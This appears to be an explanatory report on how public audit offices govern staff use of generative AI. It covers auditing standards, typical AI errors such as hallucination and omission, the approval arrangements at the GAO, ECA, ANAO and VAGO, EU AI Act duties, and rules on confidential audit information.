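# Human Oversight and Governance of Generative AI in Public Audit Offices

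## What public audit offices do and what standards their work must meet

A supreme audit institution is the independent public body that audits a government's spending and performance. Examples include the National Audit Office in the United Kingdom, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in the United States and the Cour des comptes in France. The European Court of Auditors (ECA) does the same job for the European Union's budget. This report calls all of them "audit offices". Most report to a parliament, which has few other ways to find out whether money was spent properly without relying on the ministry that spent it.

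In recent years many audit offices have begun to give their staff generative AI, which is software that produces text, code or images in answer to an instruction. Most of it runs on large language models. Auditors use it to read evidence, analyse data and draft reports. It can save a great deal of time, but it can also put a false statement into a document that a legislature will treat as established fact. An office that allows it therefore needs rules on who approves a tool, what information may enter it, who checks its output and who signs the result. Those rules have to fit institutions and auditing standards that are mostly older than the technology.

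Public audit offices mainly do financial, compliance and performance audits. The usual definitions come from *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (ISSAI 100, 2019), by the International Organization of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI). In a financial audit, auditors gather enough evidence to give an opinion on whether an entity's financial statements are free from material misstatement due to fraud or error. A misstatement is material if it is likely to influence the decisions of people who rely on the statements. In a compliance audit, they check whether activities and transactions follow the laws, budget resolutions or agreed terms that govern them. In a performance audit, they ask whether a programme runs with economy, efficiency and effectiveness and, if it doesn't, why.

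In a financial audit, the auditor tests accounts that the ministry has already prepared. In a performance audit, the auditors normally choose the subject and criteria and do the measuring themselves. This involves more reading and drafting, so generative AI has more to offer in performance audits. There are also fewer totals that have to add up, so its mistakes are probably harder to notice.

### Who answers for the work

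Under ISSAI 100, the auditor is the head of the office and the people to whom the head delegates audits. Who the head is depends on the form of the institution, and three forms are common.

Many countries have an auditor general, a single person who holds the audit office's powers. Examples include the UK's Comptroller and Auditor General, Kenya's Auditor-General and the US Comptroller General, who runs the GAO. Staff do the work under delegated authority, but the auditor general is responsible for the reports, including any errors such as a citation to a regulation that does not exist.

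Other offices have a board whose members decide together. The Netherlands Court of Audit has a board of three, and the ECA has one member for each EU country. Despite its name, the ECA cannot pass judgments. One ECA member steers each report and a chamber or the full college adopts it, so the other members vote on work they did not supervise. If AI helped draft the report, they depend on the reporting member and staff to have checked it, and the board has to decide how much it wants to know about those checks before voting.

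Courts of accounts, such as those in France, Spain, Italy, Portugal and Morocco, consist of judges. According to INTOSAI, they have authority over state accountants and other officials who must account to them, and they may issue legally binding decisions as well as ordinary reports. An error can therefore cost an official money, and that official can demand to know the evidence and the reasons. Courts of accounts have had their own forum, JURISAI, since 2015. It became a related entity of INTOSAI in 2025, according to *Key Adoptions, Endorsements, and Appointments Made at INCOSAI XXV* by Du, the editor of INTOSAI's journal.

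The forms of public audit office overlap. Members of Germany's Bundesrechnungshof, for example, have the independence of judges and decide in small colleges, but they do not try cases.

### How a finding comes about

A finding is the conclusion auditors reach when they compare their evidence with the rule or standard that applied. Suppose a ministry pays households to insulate their homes, and the audit office decides to examine the scheme.

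The team first agrees with the ministry on the audit's subject, scope, data access and contact persons. It then studies how the scheme works, considers where things are most likely to go wrong, including through fraud, and writes a plan that sets out the criteria for judging the scheme. One criterion, taken from the scheme's own rules, is that an inspector must certify each installation before the ministry pays.

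The auditors next gather audit evidence, the information that supports a finding. They draw 200 payments at random, look for the certificate behind each one, interview regional staff and visit some of the houses. They find no certificate for 46 of the payments. INTOSAI requires evidence to be sufficient and appropriate. Evidence is sufficient if there is enough to persuade a knowledgeable person that the finding is reasonable, and appropriate if it is relevant, valid and reliable. Finding 46 certificates missing in a random sample of 200 would probably be sufficient evidence, but its reliability depends on how well the team searched.

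The team records all this in its working papers. Under ISSAI 100, an experienced auditor with no prior knowledge of the audit must be able to understand from them what the team did, what evidence it obtained and how it reasoned on the significant points. For the missing certificates, the papers need to include the list of payments, the sampling method, a copy of whatever each payment file contained, the interview notes, and the reason the team treated a certificate dated a week after payment as missing.

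The engagement leader, the auditor responsible for directing, supervising and reviewing the audit, reviews the papers and questions the weak points. Many audit offices add a reviewer from outside the team. The ministry, as the auditee, then sees the preliminary finding and replies that one regional office kept its certificates in a separate system. The team finds 11 of them there, which reduces the figure from 46 to 35. In the published report, the audit office gives the corrected figure, explains how it was reached and recommends a remedy. It later checks whether the ministry has acted.

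The auditee's reply reveals many errors, but mostly those that count against the auditee. A ministry will dispute a finding that wrongly accuses it, but it has no reason to mention a problem that the auditors missed.

### Generative AI and its failures

Much of what goes wrong with generative AI stems from how it works. In ECA Journal (2026), the ECA's periodical, the journalist Matt Stroud asks readers to imagine a system with billions of tiny dials. After each wrong answer during training, the dials are turned slightly in the direction that would have made the answer less wrong. After enough examples, the system has learned the statistical patterns in its training data. A language model then writes by repeatedly picking a likely next piece of text, which does not guarantee that the text agrees with the audit file. Current models make far fewer errors than those of 2023, and tools that search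 an office's own documents before answering make fewer still, but four kinds of failure still matter to an auditor.

The best-known mistake is "hallucination", where AI produces a fact, quotation or reference that has no source. In the insulation audit, a draft might cite a paragraph of the scheme's rules that does not exist, in the same style as the real ones. A reviewer who opens the rules will catch it, but the volume of material to check makes this difficult. In his editorial for the same issue of ECA Journal, Gaston Moonen worries as much about how much AI produces, and therefore how much people must review, as about the mistakes themselves.

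Omissions are worse in one respect, because a reviewer has no wrong sentence to find. An AI summary of 300 pages of board minutes might leave out the one line in which an official warned that regional offices were skipping inspections. A reviewer could confirm every statement in the summary against the minutes and still miss the most important thing in the file, and the ministry, as already noted, won't bring it up.

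Bias is a systematic tilt in an AI system's output. It often comes from the data. Stroud points out that the same training method yields dramatically different systems when applied to different data. If an office uses AI to rank regions by risk, and its records come mostly from regions already audited, auditors may keep returning to the same places. Wording can also introduce bias, for instance when a tool summarises one side's documents more fully or more kindly than the other's. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Sector Auditing* (Genaro-Moya, López-Hernández and Godz, 2025) considers bias among the risks of public-sector AI for audit offices, alongside privacy, confidentiality, security and transparency. The paper describes its analysis as conceptual and exploratory, so it identifies risks to look for but does not measure how often they occur.

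Finally, answers vary between runs. The software usually chooses partly at random among likely continuations, and suppliers change their models, so the same question about the same documents can produce a count of 46 missing certificates on Monday and 43 on Thursday. This is a problem for auditing because one standard way to obtain evidence is reperformance, where the auditor repeats a procedure and compares the results. If the AI step gives a different answer each time, a colleague who repeats it can neither confirm nor refute the original result, and someone has to recheck the certificates.

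### What the existing standards require

INTOSAI cannot require audit offices to follow its standards, and the principles in ISSAI 100 do not override national law. An office can use these principles as a basis for its own standards or for national standards, or to adopt the full set of International Standards of Supreme Audit Institutions (ISSAIs). It is bound by the standards it declares that it applies. If it adopts the ISSAIs outright, its auditors must comply with every one that is relevant to the audit. INTOSAI's *What does a reference to the ISSAIs mean?* explains that an office that cites the ISSAIs in a report also implies that it meets the organisational requirements of ISSAI 130 and ISSAI 140. An office that makes this claim must apply its ethics code and quality system to AI, rather than treating AI as only an IT matter.

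ISSAI 130, the code of ethics, sets out five principles: integrity; independence and objectivity; competence; professional behaviour; and confidentiality and transparency. It builds on INTOSAI's separate principles on independence, the Lima and Mexico declarations. Confidentiality bears on AI most directly, because pasting an auditee's document into a chatbot on the open internet discloses it to a third party. Competence is the next most relevant, because an auditor who could not have done the task unaided may not notice that the chatbot's answer is wrong.

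ISSAI 140 requires the office to run a system of quality management, so that the quality of its work does not depend on which team does it. The related changes to ISSAI 100 took effect on 1 January 2025. The system covers the office's risk assessment, governance and leadership, ethics, acceptance and performance of engagements, resources, information and communication, and monitoring and remediation. Generative AI affects nearly all of these areas. For example, an AI tool is a resource, its errors are a quality risk, and monitoring requires the office to review the tool after approving it.

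ISSAI 100 also calls for professional scepticism, an alert and questioning attitude towards the evidence. Auditors may use the work of experts or other auditors, but they need evidence of its quality, and the office keeps sole responsibility for its report. This rule was written with people in mind, but an office should arguably be just as responsible when the help comes from software.

In the United States the main text is the GAO's *Government Auditing Standards*, known as the Yellow Book. Federal law requires its use by federal inspectors general and in audits of many bodies that spend large amounts of federal money. It divides a finding into criteria (what should have happened), condition (what did happen), cause (why) and effect (the result). A supervisor must review the evidence behind the findings before the report is issued, and the audit file must document that review. Auditors must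 also assess the reliability of computer-processed information, whether the auditee supplied it or they extracted it themselves. This requirement is decades older than chatbots but fits their output fairly well.

For financial audits there is another layer, the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes chiefly with private firms in mind. INTOSAI has built them into its own financial audit standards, and the requirements on the auditor are the same in both. Four of them bear most on AI:

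- ISA 200 requires professional judgement and scepticism throughout the audit.
- ISA 220 (Revised) makes the engagement partner, the equivalent of an engagement leader, responsible for the direction, supervision and review of the work. Its application material also warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.
- ISA 230 governs documentation, including who did each piece of work, who reviewed it, and when.
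- ISA 500 requires the auditor to consider whether information is relevant and reliable before using it as evidence.

Together, these standards mean that auditors can rarely rely on an AI answer alone. For example, an auditor can use an AI summary of board minutes to find the relevant passages, but the minutes themselves are the evidence of what the board decided.

### Is there a binding standard on generative AI?

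As of early December 2026, there appears to be no binding international standard specifically for generative AI in public audit. INTOSAI's congress, INCOSAI, had the most obvious chance to call for one. It is the organisation's highest decision-making body and meets every three years (Royal Audit Authority of Bhutan, 2025). AI in auditing was one of two technical themes at the twenty-fifth congress, held in Sharm El-Sheikh in October 2025. About 650 people attended from nearly 145 audit offices and INTOSAI bodies, according to the congress's Egyptian chair, Youssef, in *The XXV INCOSAI*.

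In INTOSAI's *Sharm El-Sheikh Declaration* (2025), the members confirmed the need for a "hybrid model", in which AI supplies efficiency and the auditor supplies expertise. They also confirmed the need for ethical use of AI, training and international cooperation, and the importance of an effective governance framework for data and technology and of auditing governments' own use of AI. On standards, they stressed that INTOSAI's bodies should work closely together so that the professional pronouncements meet the requirements of a fast-changing environment. The declaration sets out a programme of work, so an office could not breach it by using a chatbot carelessly.

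Du lists no standard on the use of AI among the pronouncements that the congress approved. She names only guidance on auditing information security, but her article still has "XXX" where the total should be, so the list may be incomplete. Egypt also presented its own AI initiative, MAAT. The General Assembly "took note" of it, which means it neither adopted nor rejected the initiative.

The Egyptian office had surveyed INTOSAI's members beforehand. Of the offices that replied, 92 per cent believed AI could improve audit results, 87 per cent saw clear advantages for risk assessment, and 90 per cent were planning to bring AI into their audits, according to Du, in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Techniques in Auditing*. More than half expected fewer routine tasks. Respondents also worried about data quality, the transparency of algorithms, governance frameworks and their own staff's digital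 skills. However, only a little over 60 offices took part, and INTOSAI has 195 full members, as Du notes in *Dedication to XXV INCOSAI*. The 90 per cent planning to use AI are therefore fifty-odd offices, or somewhat more than a quarter of the membership, and offices interested in AI may well have been more likely to reply. The questions were also about AI in general, and about beliefs and plans.

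Thirteen offices contributed 24 case studies of applications and strategies, and Du again draws the lesson of a hybrid approach from them. That lesson is easy to agree on because it keeps a human involved without specifying which human, at what point, or with how much time to review. Some of the examples from the congress had little to do with generative AI. Indian auditors who could not reach plantation sites used image analysis on satellite pictures to estimate tree height and canopy density, and they searched procurement data for bidders who shared an IP address. Kenya's pilot reviews financial statements from over 9,000 entities and takes three to five seconds for work that used to take between half an hour and several days, but Du gives no error rate. Helen Margetts of the University of Oxford told the delegates that governments cannot release systems that are "85% correct", and it would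 be useful to know how accurate the auditors' own systems are.

Public audit offices have begun to adopt AI, but unevenly. The UK's National Audit Office uses generative AI to help review board minutes, Saudi Arabia's General Court of Audit gives its financial auditors an AI knowledge base, and the European Court of Auditors has an AI strategy with one of its members in charge of it. Nobody seems to have counted how many offices have moved beyond pilots.

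The IAASB has gone further than INTOSAI, though it has not issued a rule on AI either. In the second half of 2025 it held eight roundtables with more than 240 participants, summarised in its *Technology Quality Management Roundtables* (2026). Participants thought the existing quality standards were still adequate, but they had trouble applying them to tools that have limited transparency, adapt over time or produce "non-deterministic outcomes", meaning answers that vary between runs. They regarded human oversight as non-negotiable and wanted firms and regulators to interpret the standards more consistently. The board chose to respond with non-binding guidance because it can produce guidance faster and revise it as the technology changes.

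The first guide came out on 11 November 2026. It covers what an AI-enabled tool is, its life cycle, the duties of the firm and the audit team, and how to assess the risks. Guides on approving tools before use, using them in an audit, and monitoring should follow between January and August 2027, according to the IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Guide Series*. The guides introduce no new requirements.

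A binding change is also coming, but it won't be specific to generative AI. In August 2026 the IAASB (2026) proposed revisions to ISA 500 and to two related standards, on responses to risk and on analytical procedures. The revisions include a new definition of audit evidence and stronger requirements for evaluating whether information is relevant and reliable. Comments are open until 15 December 2026, so the wording may still change. The board deliberately wrote principles rather than rules for particular technologies, and there is a good case for this because rules written for the chatbots of 2023 would already seem dated. However, each office must work out for itself what "reliable" means for a machine-written summary, and two conscientious offices may reach different answers. INTOSAI's framework also includes the ISAs only for financial audits, so the revision will not directly govern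 performance audits, where much of the reading and drafting takes place.

National bodies have filled some of the gap. In October 2026, the American Institute of CPAs, whose standards the Yellow Book incorporates for financial audits, issued a practice aid warning that AI can distort evidence and judgement unless firms strengthen controls, supervision and scepticism (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). The UK's audit regulator also has guidance. IDI, the INTOSAI development arm that helps audit offices build capacity, has a policy that took effect on 1 June 2026 and binds its own staff but not audit offices (IDI, 2026). IDI's corporate support department drafted the policy, all staff had the chance to comment, and the Director General approved it. A review is due in 2027.

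## Deciding who governs the use of AI

No auditing standard names the person or body that should approve an AI tool, so each office has to decide for itself. It should do this before it writes rules about data or checking AI output, because someone needs the authority to make those rules, refuse a tool, or withdraw one even if staff like it. Whoever is accountable for the published report also needs to know which AI tools staff are using. The GAO, the ECA and the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) have published their arrangements, which are useful to compare because they differ.

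### Three arrangements

The GAO has three layers of authority over AI, according to its *AI Strategy* (August 2026). Its Executive Committee set up a Technology and Data governance board, which oversees new technology and decides what to invest in. The board chartered an AI Council, which examines each proposed use case (one defined purpose for an AI tool) and recommends whether to adopt, change or end it. The chief technology officer and the chief scientist co-chair the Council. Its other members include the heads of information, information security, data and the Innovation Lab, where the GAO tries out new tools.

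This keeps the final decision away from the people who work most closely with the technology, but not entirely, because the Council's two chairs also advise the board. The board will therefore hear about a proposal largely from the people who recommended it. The members the GAO names all hold technical or scientific posts. Auditors should judge whether a machine-written summary is acceptable as audit evidence, but the GAO describes its analysts and audit teams only as "critical inputs" to the system.

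The European Court of Auditors (ECA)'s *Artificial Intelligence strategy 2026-2030* describes two AI committees. The Steering Committee, created in 2025, oversees the development and use of AI, sets priorities among projects that cross departments and decides how to allocate licences. The Advisory Committee coordinates risk assessment and advises on legal compliance. It includes the data protection officer, the information security officer and representatives of the data team, the legal department and the audit chambers. Its chair, the "AI Act correspondent", is also the ECA's contact with the European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises EU institutions under the AI Act.

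However, the Advisory Committee only advises, and the ECA doesn't mention any power to block a project. An office that copies this design should probably require its steering committee to record its reasons whenever it goes against the advice.

ANAO relies more on named individuals. Its executive board oversees AI, and the Auditor-General approved its AI policy. In a statement of 26 June 2026, ANAO names its chief operating officer as the "accountable official", who oversees implementation and reports high-risk uses. The head of systems assurance and data analytics is the chief AI officer. The office keeps an internal register of AI applications and reports them to a committee under the board. Audit teams must document any use of AI in their audit planning, and test and review the output. ANAO doesn't explain who approves a specific use of AI in an audit.

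ANAO's structure comes partly from a government-wide policy that requires agencies to nominate accountable officials and publish statements about AI. *External Reporting Australia* (APS AI Tracker, 2026) reports that the standard-setting agency of that name also has accountable officials and an internal register. It is debatable whether such a policy should bind an auditor.

A small office could not staff the GAO's committees. The ANAO's arrangement is the easiest to copy because it needs little more than one responsible official, a register and a board that reads the register. Its weakness is that the responsible official is the chief operating officer, and people in that job usually want the savings AI could bring. Someone else, preferably an experienced auditor, should therefore be able to object.

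### One proposal on its way through the GAO

Suppose a GAO team is auditing a grant scheme like the insulation programme. The team has 8,000 payment files and wants a language model to check whether each one contains an inspector's certificate.

The team submits the idea through the Innovation Lab, which already collects suggestions from staff. The AI Council then screens it against criteria such as readiness, return on investment, fit with the agency's mission and whether to buy or build. The certificate search would probably do well on all four. GAO is also planning a framework that would require the team to document its data sources, processing steps and any outside suppliers.

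None of the four criteria covers what happens when the tool is wrong. The agency will probably point out a certificate that the tool missed, but probably won't say so if the tool reports one that doesn't exist. A screening form should therefore include a separate question for each type of error.

The next step is a pilot, which the GAO intends to run for every broad use case, on a scale and for a period proportionate to it. It also wants the evaluation criteria settled when it approves the pilot, so that the team collects the right data from the start. In this example, auditors might agree on how many phantom certificates they would tolerate, then read 500 files by hand and compare their results with the tool's. If they set the limit afterwards, when they are used to the tool, they will be tempted to accept whatever error rate they found.

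If the pilot goes well, the Council recommends the use case and the board approves it for the whole agency. The agency then adds it to a central inventory on the intranet, with a version on the public website. A team auditing farm grants, for example, can find it there instead of building the same thing again.

That second team may not need its own pilot, because narrower uses under an approved application are subject to continuing quality checks instead. However, the GAO doesn't say how to tell a broad use from a narrow one. Searching farm files for a land deed is close to the original purpose, but asking the same model which farmers look likely to have cheated is a different task and should go back to the Council, even if only the wording of the prompt changes.

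If monitoring shows that an approved tool has missed its thresholds for cost, schedule or performance, the Council and the board "will consider suspending or terminating" it. If the supplier changes the model and the tool starts to overlook handwritten certificates, someone has to notice, measure the problem and take it to the Council, and other teams may still be using the tool in the meantime. An engagement leader should be able to stop using the tool the same day without waiting for a committee.

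### How much of the GAO's process exists

Much of the strategy describes what the GAO plans to do. The GAO rates its own maturity in five areas as foundational (exploratory and early), developing (more structured and consistent) or advanced. It rates governance, the choice of use cases, workforce and monitoring as developing, and data and infrastructure as foundational.

| Step | In place in August 2026 | Still to come |
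|---|---|---|
| Submission | A channel for staff suggestions | Updated guidance on how to submit them |
| Screening | Criteria, templates and a regular cycle of reviews | A process that ensures attention to human review and data security; the framework for documenting data sources |
| Pilot | General GAO practices for designing pilots | An expanded process for designing and evaluating AI pilots |
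| Approval | The board, and a Council with an updated charter | Standard operating procedures and additional controls |
| Inventory | Lists on the intranet and the public website | Regular updates |
| Monitoring and suspension | AI in the agency's risk register | Thresholds, a stated risk appetite, and a way to track costs and benefits |

The GAO can take in, review and approve a proposal for an AI tool, but it hasn't yet settled how badly a tool must perform before the agency considers switching it off. Building the process in this order is natural, but it is risky because the GAO has kept developing and piloting tools since it published its first AI use case in early 2024.

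These ratings are the GAO's own, and it plans to develop metrics for them before the 2027 update. It still deserves credit for publishing its gaps in more detail than the ECA's strategy or ANAO's statement does. An office starting now could avoid the worst of these gaps by approving only tools that have a written stopping rule, even a crude one.

### How ANAO changed its rules

ANAO's first rules on generative AI covered tools that were publicly available online. In July 2023 the Australian government released the Digital Transformation Agency's *Interim guidance on government use of public generative AI tools* (2023), and ANAO had its own draft a month later. The government revised its guidance in November. ANAO updated its draft to match in June 2024, and again in August to clarify how the rules applied to audit work. The approved version, ANAO's *Use of Public Generative Artificial Intelligence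 Platforms Guideline* (2024), took effect in October 2024, fourteen months after the first draft.

The main rule in that version was that staff must assume anything they type into a public tool will become public, so they could not enter any information from an audit. They could still use such tools to brainstorm or draft outside audit work, as long as a person reviewed the result. The chief security officer's team owned the document, and it reads like a security document, with advice on passwords and suspicious links. *‘We need to learn how those machines work’*, an undated news report by Brookes, describes an equally cautious office, which had ruled out AI for consequential decisions and would not deploy generative tools before a thorough risk assessment.

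By July 2025 the Auditor-General had approved a wider policy covering public tools, licensed "enterprise" tools and the use of AI in audits. At the time, ANAO was running a trial of Microsoft Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office software. By June 2026 it had adopted Copilot across the office. It had also added the chief AI officer, cut the number of accountable officials from two to one and changed which committee received reports on AI.

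The 2024 guideline defined a tool as public if ANAO had neither assessed its security nor signed a contract with the supplier. ANAO could therefore introduce Copilot under separate rules without changing the ban on public tools. If the guideline had banned "chatbots" instead, ANAO would have had to rewrite it before adopting one.

Events mattered more than scheduled reviews. The June 2024 draft was due for review in June 2025, but ANAO replaced it within about two months. An annual review is a sensible minimum, but an office should also review its rules when it considers a new kind of tool, when the law changes or when something goes wrong.

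We can't tell from this history whether ANAO was right to adopt Copilot, because its statement includes no results from the trial. ANAO calls Copilot low risk because it runs in the office's secure environment, doesn't use the office's data to train models, and is subject to governance, logging and evaluation. Most of these reasons address the 2023 concern about information leaks and have little bearing on whether Copilot summarises a contract correctly.

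### What the EU AI Act asks of an audit office

Audit offices in the EU must also make their rules comply with the EU's 2024 AI Act. Under the Act, an office that uses an AI system is a "deployer", while the company that develops and sells it is the "provider" and has most of the duties. An office that builds its own tool may be both.

The dates changed in July 2026, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The dates that matter most to an audit office are now these:

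- **2 February 2025:** The duty on AI literacy began to apply, along with the first bans on harmful practices. Since the amendment, deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.
- **2 August 2026:** Most of the remaining rules began to apply, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. One of them requires deployers to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. It makes an exception if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility, which should normally cover an audit report.
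- **2 December 2027:** The duties begin for "high-risk" systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment and the administration of justice. The original date was 2 August 2026.
- **2 August 2030:** Providers and deployers must bring high-risk systems meant for public authorities into line by this date, even if the systems were in use before the duties began.

The Act requires little beyond the literacy and disclosure rules when auditors use AI to search documents, summarise them and draft text in an ordinary audit. The deployer of a high-risk system has many more duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. A public body must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports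 on a method for EU-funded researchers that might serve as a model for this assessment. The method rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right and does not average across rights, so mild effects on some rights cannot offset a serious harm to another.

The European Court of Auditors (ECA) has promised to assess each of its AI use cases against the risk categories in the EU AI Act. The clearest high-risk candidate in its strategy is in recruitment rather than auditing. The ECA is considering AI for a first screening of job applicants, with the selection panel making the final decision. Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, analysing and filtering applications in a way that may restrict access to jobs is high-risk, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas. Leaving the final decision to a panel would not change this. Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, explains that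 under the draft, the Act requires human involvement in high-risk systems, but this involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk.

Courts of accounts will find it harder to tell whether their AI systems are high-risk. Annex III of the AI Act covers systems that help "a judicial authority" to research and interpret facts and law, and to apply the law to a concrete set of facts (European Union, 2024), but the Act doesn't define a judicial authority. Judges at a court of accounts do this work when they decide whether an official must repay missing money, so a tool that reads the accounts and suggests whether the official broke a rule would very likely be high-risk. The category doesn't seem to cover the same court's performance audit of a housing scheme, because the court isn't judging anyone.

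The difficult cases lie in between. An audit team might use AI to look for irregular payments, and the findings might later lead to proceedings against the person who approved them. The tool would then have helped establish facts for judges, although nobody bought it for that purpose. The Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, so a court should record what each tool is for and reassess it before using its output in a case. The court might also take on the provider's duties, because the Act treats a deployer as the provider if it repurposes a general tool for a high-risk use.

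Narrow procedural and preparatory tasks that pose no significant risk, such as sorting incoming files, are exempt. The official's own lawyer would also be free of these duties, since Cuatrecasas notes that lawyers' tools fall outside the justice category. However, the European Commission (2026) states in the draft guidelines that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Until the Court does so, a court of accounts would be wise to treat AI in its judicial work as high-risk.

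### Central approval or room to experiment

Legal duties like these are one argument for central approval, since an office can't expect an audit team to classify its own software under the AI Act. Another is that one team's careless upload can make auditees lose trust in the whole office. A third is that two teams with different tools might treat similar ministries differently.

The argument for letting teams experiment is that a committee doesn't know where AI will help. In an ECA pilot, staff used AI to fill in audit checklists and found that rewording and regrouping the questions would considerably improve the answers. A steering committee probably could not have learned this from a business case. The ECA drew on two years of staff experiments when it wrote its current strategy, although it now expects AI work to require larger projects and stronger coordination.

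Slow approval can also lead staff to use AI without authorisation. The GAO lists this "shadow AI" among its risks. An auditor with a deadline and 300 pages to read can paste them into a free chatbot within a minute. Confidential text is then on someone else's servers, the office has no record of it, and the reviewer doesn't know that a machine wrote the summary. A strict ban may make this worse if people hide uses they would otherwise have asked about.

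Giving all staff a decent approved tool probably does more to prevent unauthorised use than another warning. Half of the ECA's staff had a general-purpose AI tool by November 2025, and the ECA planned to provide one to everyone by early 2026. But none of the three offices reports how much unauthorised use occurs or how long it takes to answer a proposal, so outsiders cannot tell which arrangement works best.

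The GAO's Innovation Lab is a reasonable compromise. It gives staff a separate space with controlled access, where they can try tools safely. This protects the data, but an auditor could still copy a result from the lab into the working papers, and the audit would then rely on a tool that nobody had approved for it. The office therefore needs a rule that nothing from an experiment can support a finding until the use case has been approved or an auditor has redone the work by other means.

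Within those limits, the centre can limit itself to approving tools, the information they may receive and broad kinds of task, while teams choose and record their own methods. If the centre promised to answer requests for approval within, say, two weeks, staff would have one less excuse for going around the process. Staff should also be able to admit past unauthorised use without punishment, at least once.

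Suppliers sometimes add AI to software an office already uses, without the office asking for it. ANAO was already using Nuix, a program for searching large sets of documents, when its supplier added an AI feature that recognises shapes and words in images. Adobe Acrobat has an automatic form-filling function that ANAO cannot switch off. ANAO now checks software updates for new AI functions before installing them. An office that waits for staff to submit proposals would miss these features, because nobody has to propose an update.

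## Deciding which tasks and information AI may handle

After an office approves a tool, it still has to decide what staff may do with it. An assistant that works well enough for drafting a meeting agenda can be a bad way to decide whether an official broke the law. Offices can sort uses by how much harm a wrong output could do and what information the tool would be given.

Some cases are easy to decide. ANAO staff book travel through CTM Scout, a service that includes a chatbot. The chatbot plays no part in audits and handles little personal information beyond names and dates of birth, so ANAO doesn't require an assessment under its AI policy.

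However, the harm an AI mistake could cause doesn't always depend on how confidential the information is. If auditors use AI to translate a letter in which an official accuses a manager of fraud, they can fix a clumsy sentence, but the official may lose their job if the letter leaks. If they ask AI to choose next year's audits from published budgets, there is little to leak, but a bad answer could leave a failing programme unexamined for years. An office that considered only confidentiality would approve the budget task despite that risk.

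The Victorian Auditor-General's Office (VAGO), which audits the Australian state of Victoria, covers both tasks and information in one definition of high-risk use. VAGO's *AI Policy* of September 2025 classifies a use as high-risk if its failure or misuse could reasonably cause significant harm to individuals, the office or public trust. The harm may come from the data, the decision the AI influences or weak controls. The Deputy Auditor-General must approve every high-risk use. The policy does not define "significant", so staff have to judge whether a use is high-risk before they can ask for approval.

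The UK's National Audit Office takes a similar approach in *The NAO's AI Strategy* (2026). It lets low-risk uses that save time spread quickly within set limits and scrutinises higher-risk uses more closely. The office plans to publish its risk assessment documents in 2026–27 and refine its thresholds the following year, which may well change which uses count as low-risk.

The harm also depends on who is using the tool. IDI advises its staff to reflect honestly on their ability to detect errors before they rely on AI output. An auditor who can't read Polish can't tell whether "may" in a translation from Polish should have been "must", so the task carries more risk for them than for a colleague who can check the translation against the original.

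The table below sorts seven common tasks. These organisations have published few rules for specific tasks, so most entries apply a general rule.

| Task | What could go wrong | Permission | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching past reports | The tool misses a relevant report | Any tool for published reports; an approved enterprise tool for drafts and working papers (VAGO) | Treat the answer as unverified and open the reports (VAGO) |
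| Summarising public documents | The summary omits the key passage | Public tools allowed (VAGO) | Check against authoritative sources (VAGO) |
| Translating | A small change of wording alters a duty | Approved tools only, if the text is confidential, personal or from a partner (IDI) | A person validates the text; test any automated process before wider use (IDI) |
| Coding interviews (labelling passages by theme) | A rare but serious complaint disappears | An approved enterprise tool, even without names (VAGO) | Document the use in the audit plan; test and review the output (ANAO) |
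| Testing transactions | The tool clears a bad payment or flags a good one | An approved enterprise tool; the Deputy Auditor-General's approval if high-risk (VAGO) | In financial audits, the usual methodology and quality checks (NAO); the chief information officer's approval for AI-written code (VAGO) |
| Drafting findings | The draft claims more than the evidence supports | No public tools for drafting in audits (ANAO, 2024); an approved enterprise tool for non-public information (VAGO) | Add the auditor's own reasoning and references (VAGO) |
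| Forming the conclusion | Nobody can defend the judgement | AI may not decide without human review and approval (VAGO) | The auditor must be able to explain and justify the decision (ANAO, 2024) |

VAGO's rule on conclusions forbids AI to make a decision without human approval, but an auditor could still ask AI for a proposed conclusion and then agree with it. An office that wants its auditors to reach their own conclusions before seeing the AI's needs a separate written rule requiring this.

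### Why audit information gets special protection

People often have no choice about giving information to an auditor. Under Australia's Auditor-General Act 1997, the Auditor-General can order anyone, including a minister, to produce documents or answer questions under oath. People can't refuse on the ground that they might incriminate themselves. The Australian National Audit Office's *Audit Manual* describes strict confidentiality provisions as the balance to these powers.

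Auditees normally cooperate, so the ANAO keeps its powers to compel information in reserve. If auditees thought their documents might end up in a chatbot, they would presumably hand over less, and more slowly. The office could then issue formal notices, but the Auditor-General must personally decide on and sign each one.

ANAO's October 2024 guideline on public AI tools listed a breach of section 36 of the Act, the confidentiality provision, first among the risks. The guideline barred audit information and all other non-public government data, whether or not it was sensitive. It made no exception for short extracts or for documents with the names removed.

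Staff could enter government information only if it was already public. The guideline also barred information obtained through an audit, but it did not explain which rule prevailed when both applied, as when a ministry emails its published annual report to the audit team. An auditor could avoid the problem by downloading the report from the ministry's website.

A question can reveal audit information even when the attached file is public. Suppose the insulation team uploads a public register of installers and asks which of them look likely to have forged certificates. The question reveals that the team suspects forgery. ANAO told staff not to enter anything that "could reveal" audit information, which includes questions like this one.

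VAGO allows only public information in public AI tools and restricts non-public information to approved enterprise tools. Public information must be lawfully and freely available, so a leaked report doesn't qualify just because it is online. Non-public information includes evidence and client data "even if de-identified". The rules also apply to contractors and to the private firms that carry out audits for the office, which matters because a firm may have its own AI tools and its own views on how to use them.

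VAGO counts Grammarly, a writing assistant, as a public tool. An auditor who uses it on a draft finding sends the finding to an outside company, though many people would think of it as a spelling checker. Staff training should probably cover writing aids, browser extensions and translation sites by name, because someone who would never paste evidence into ChatGPT may use one of these without thinking.

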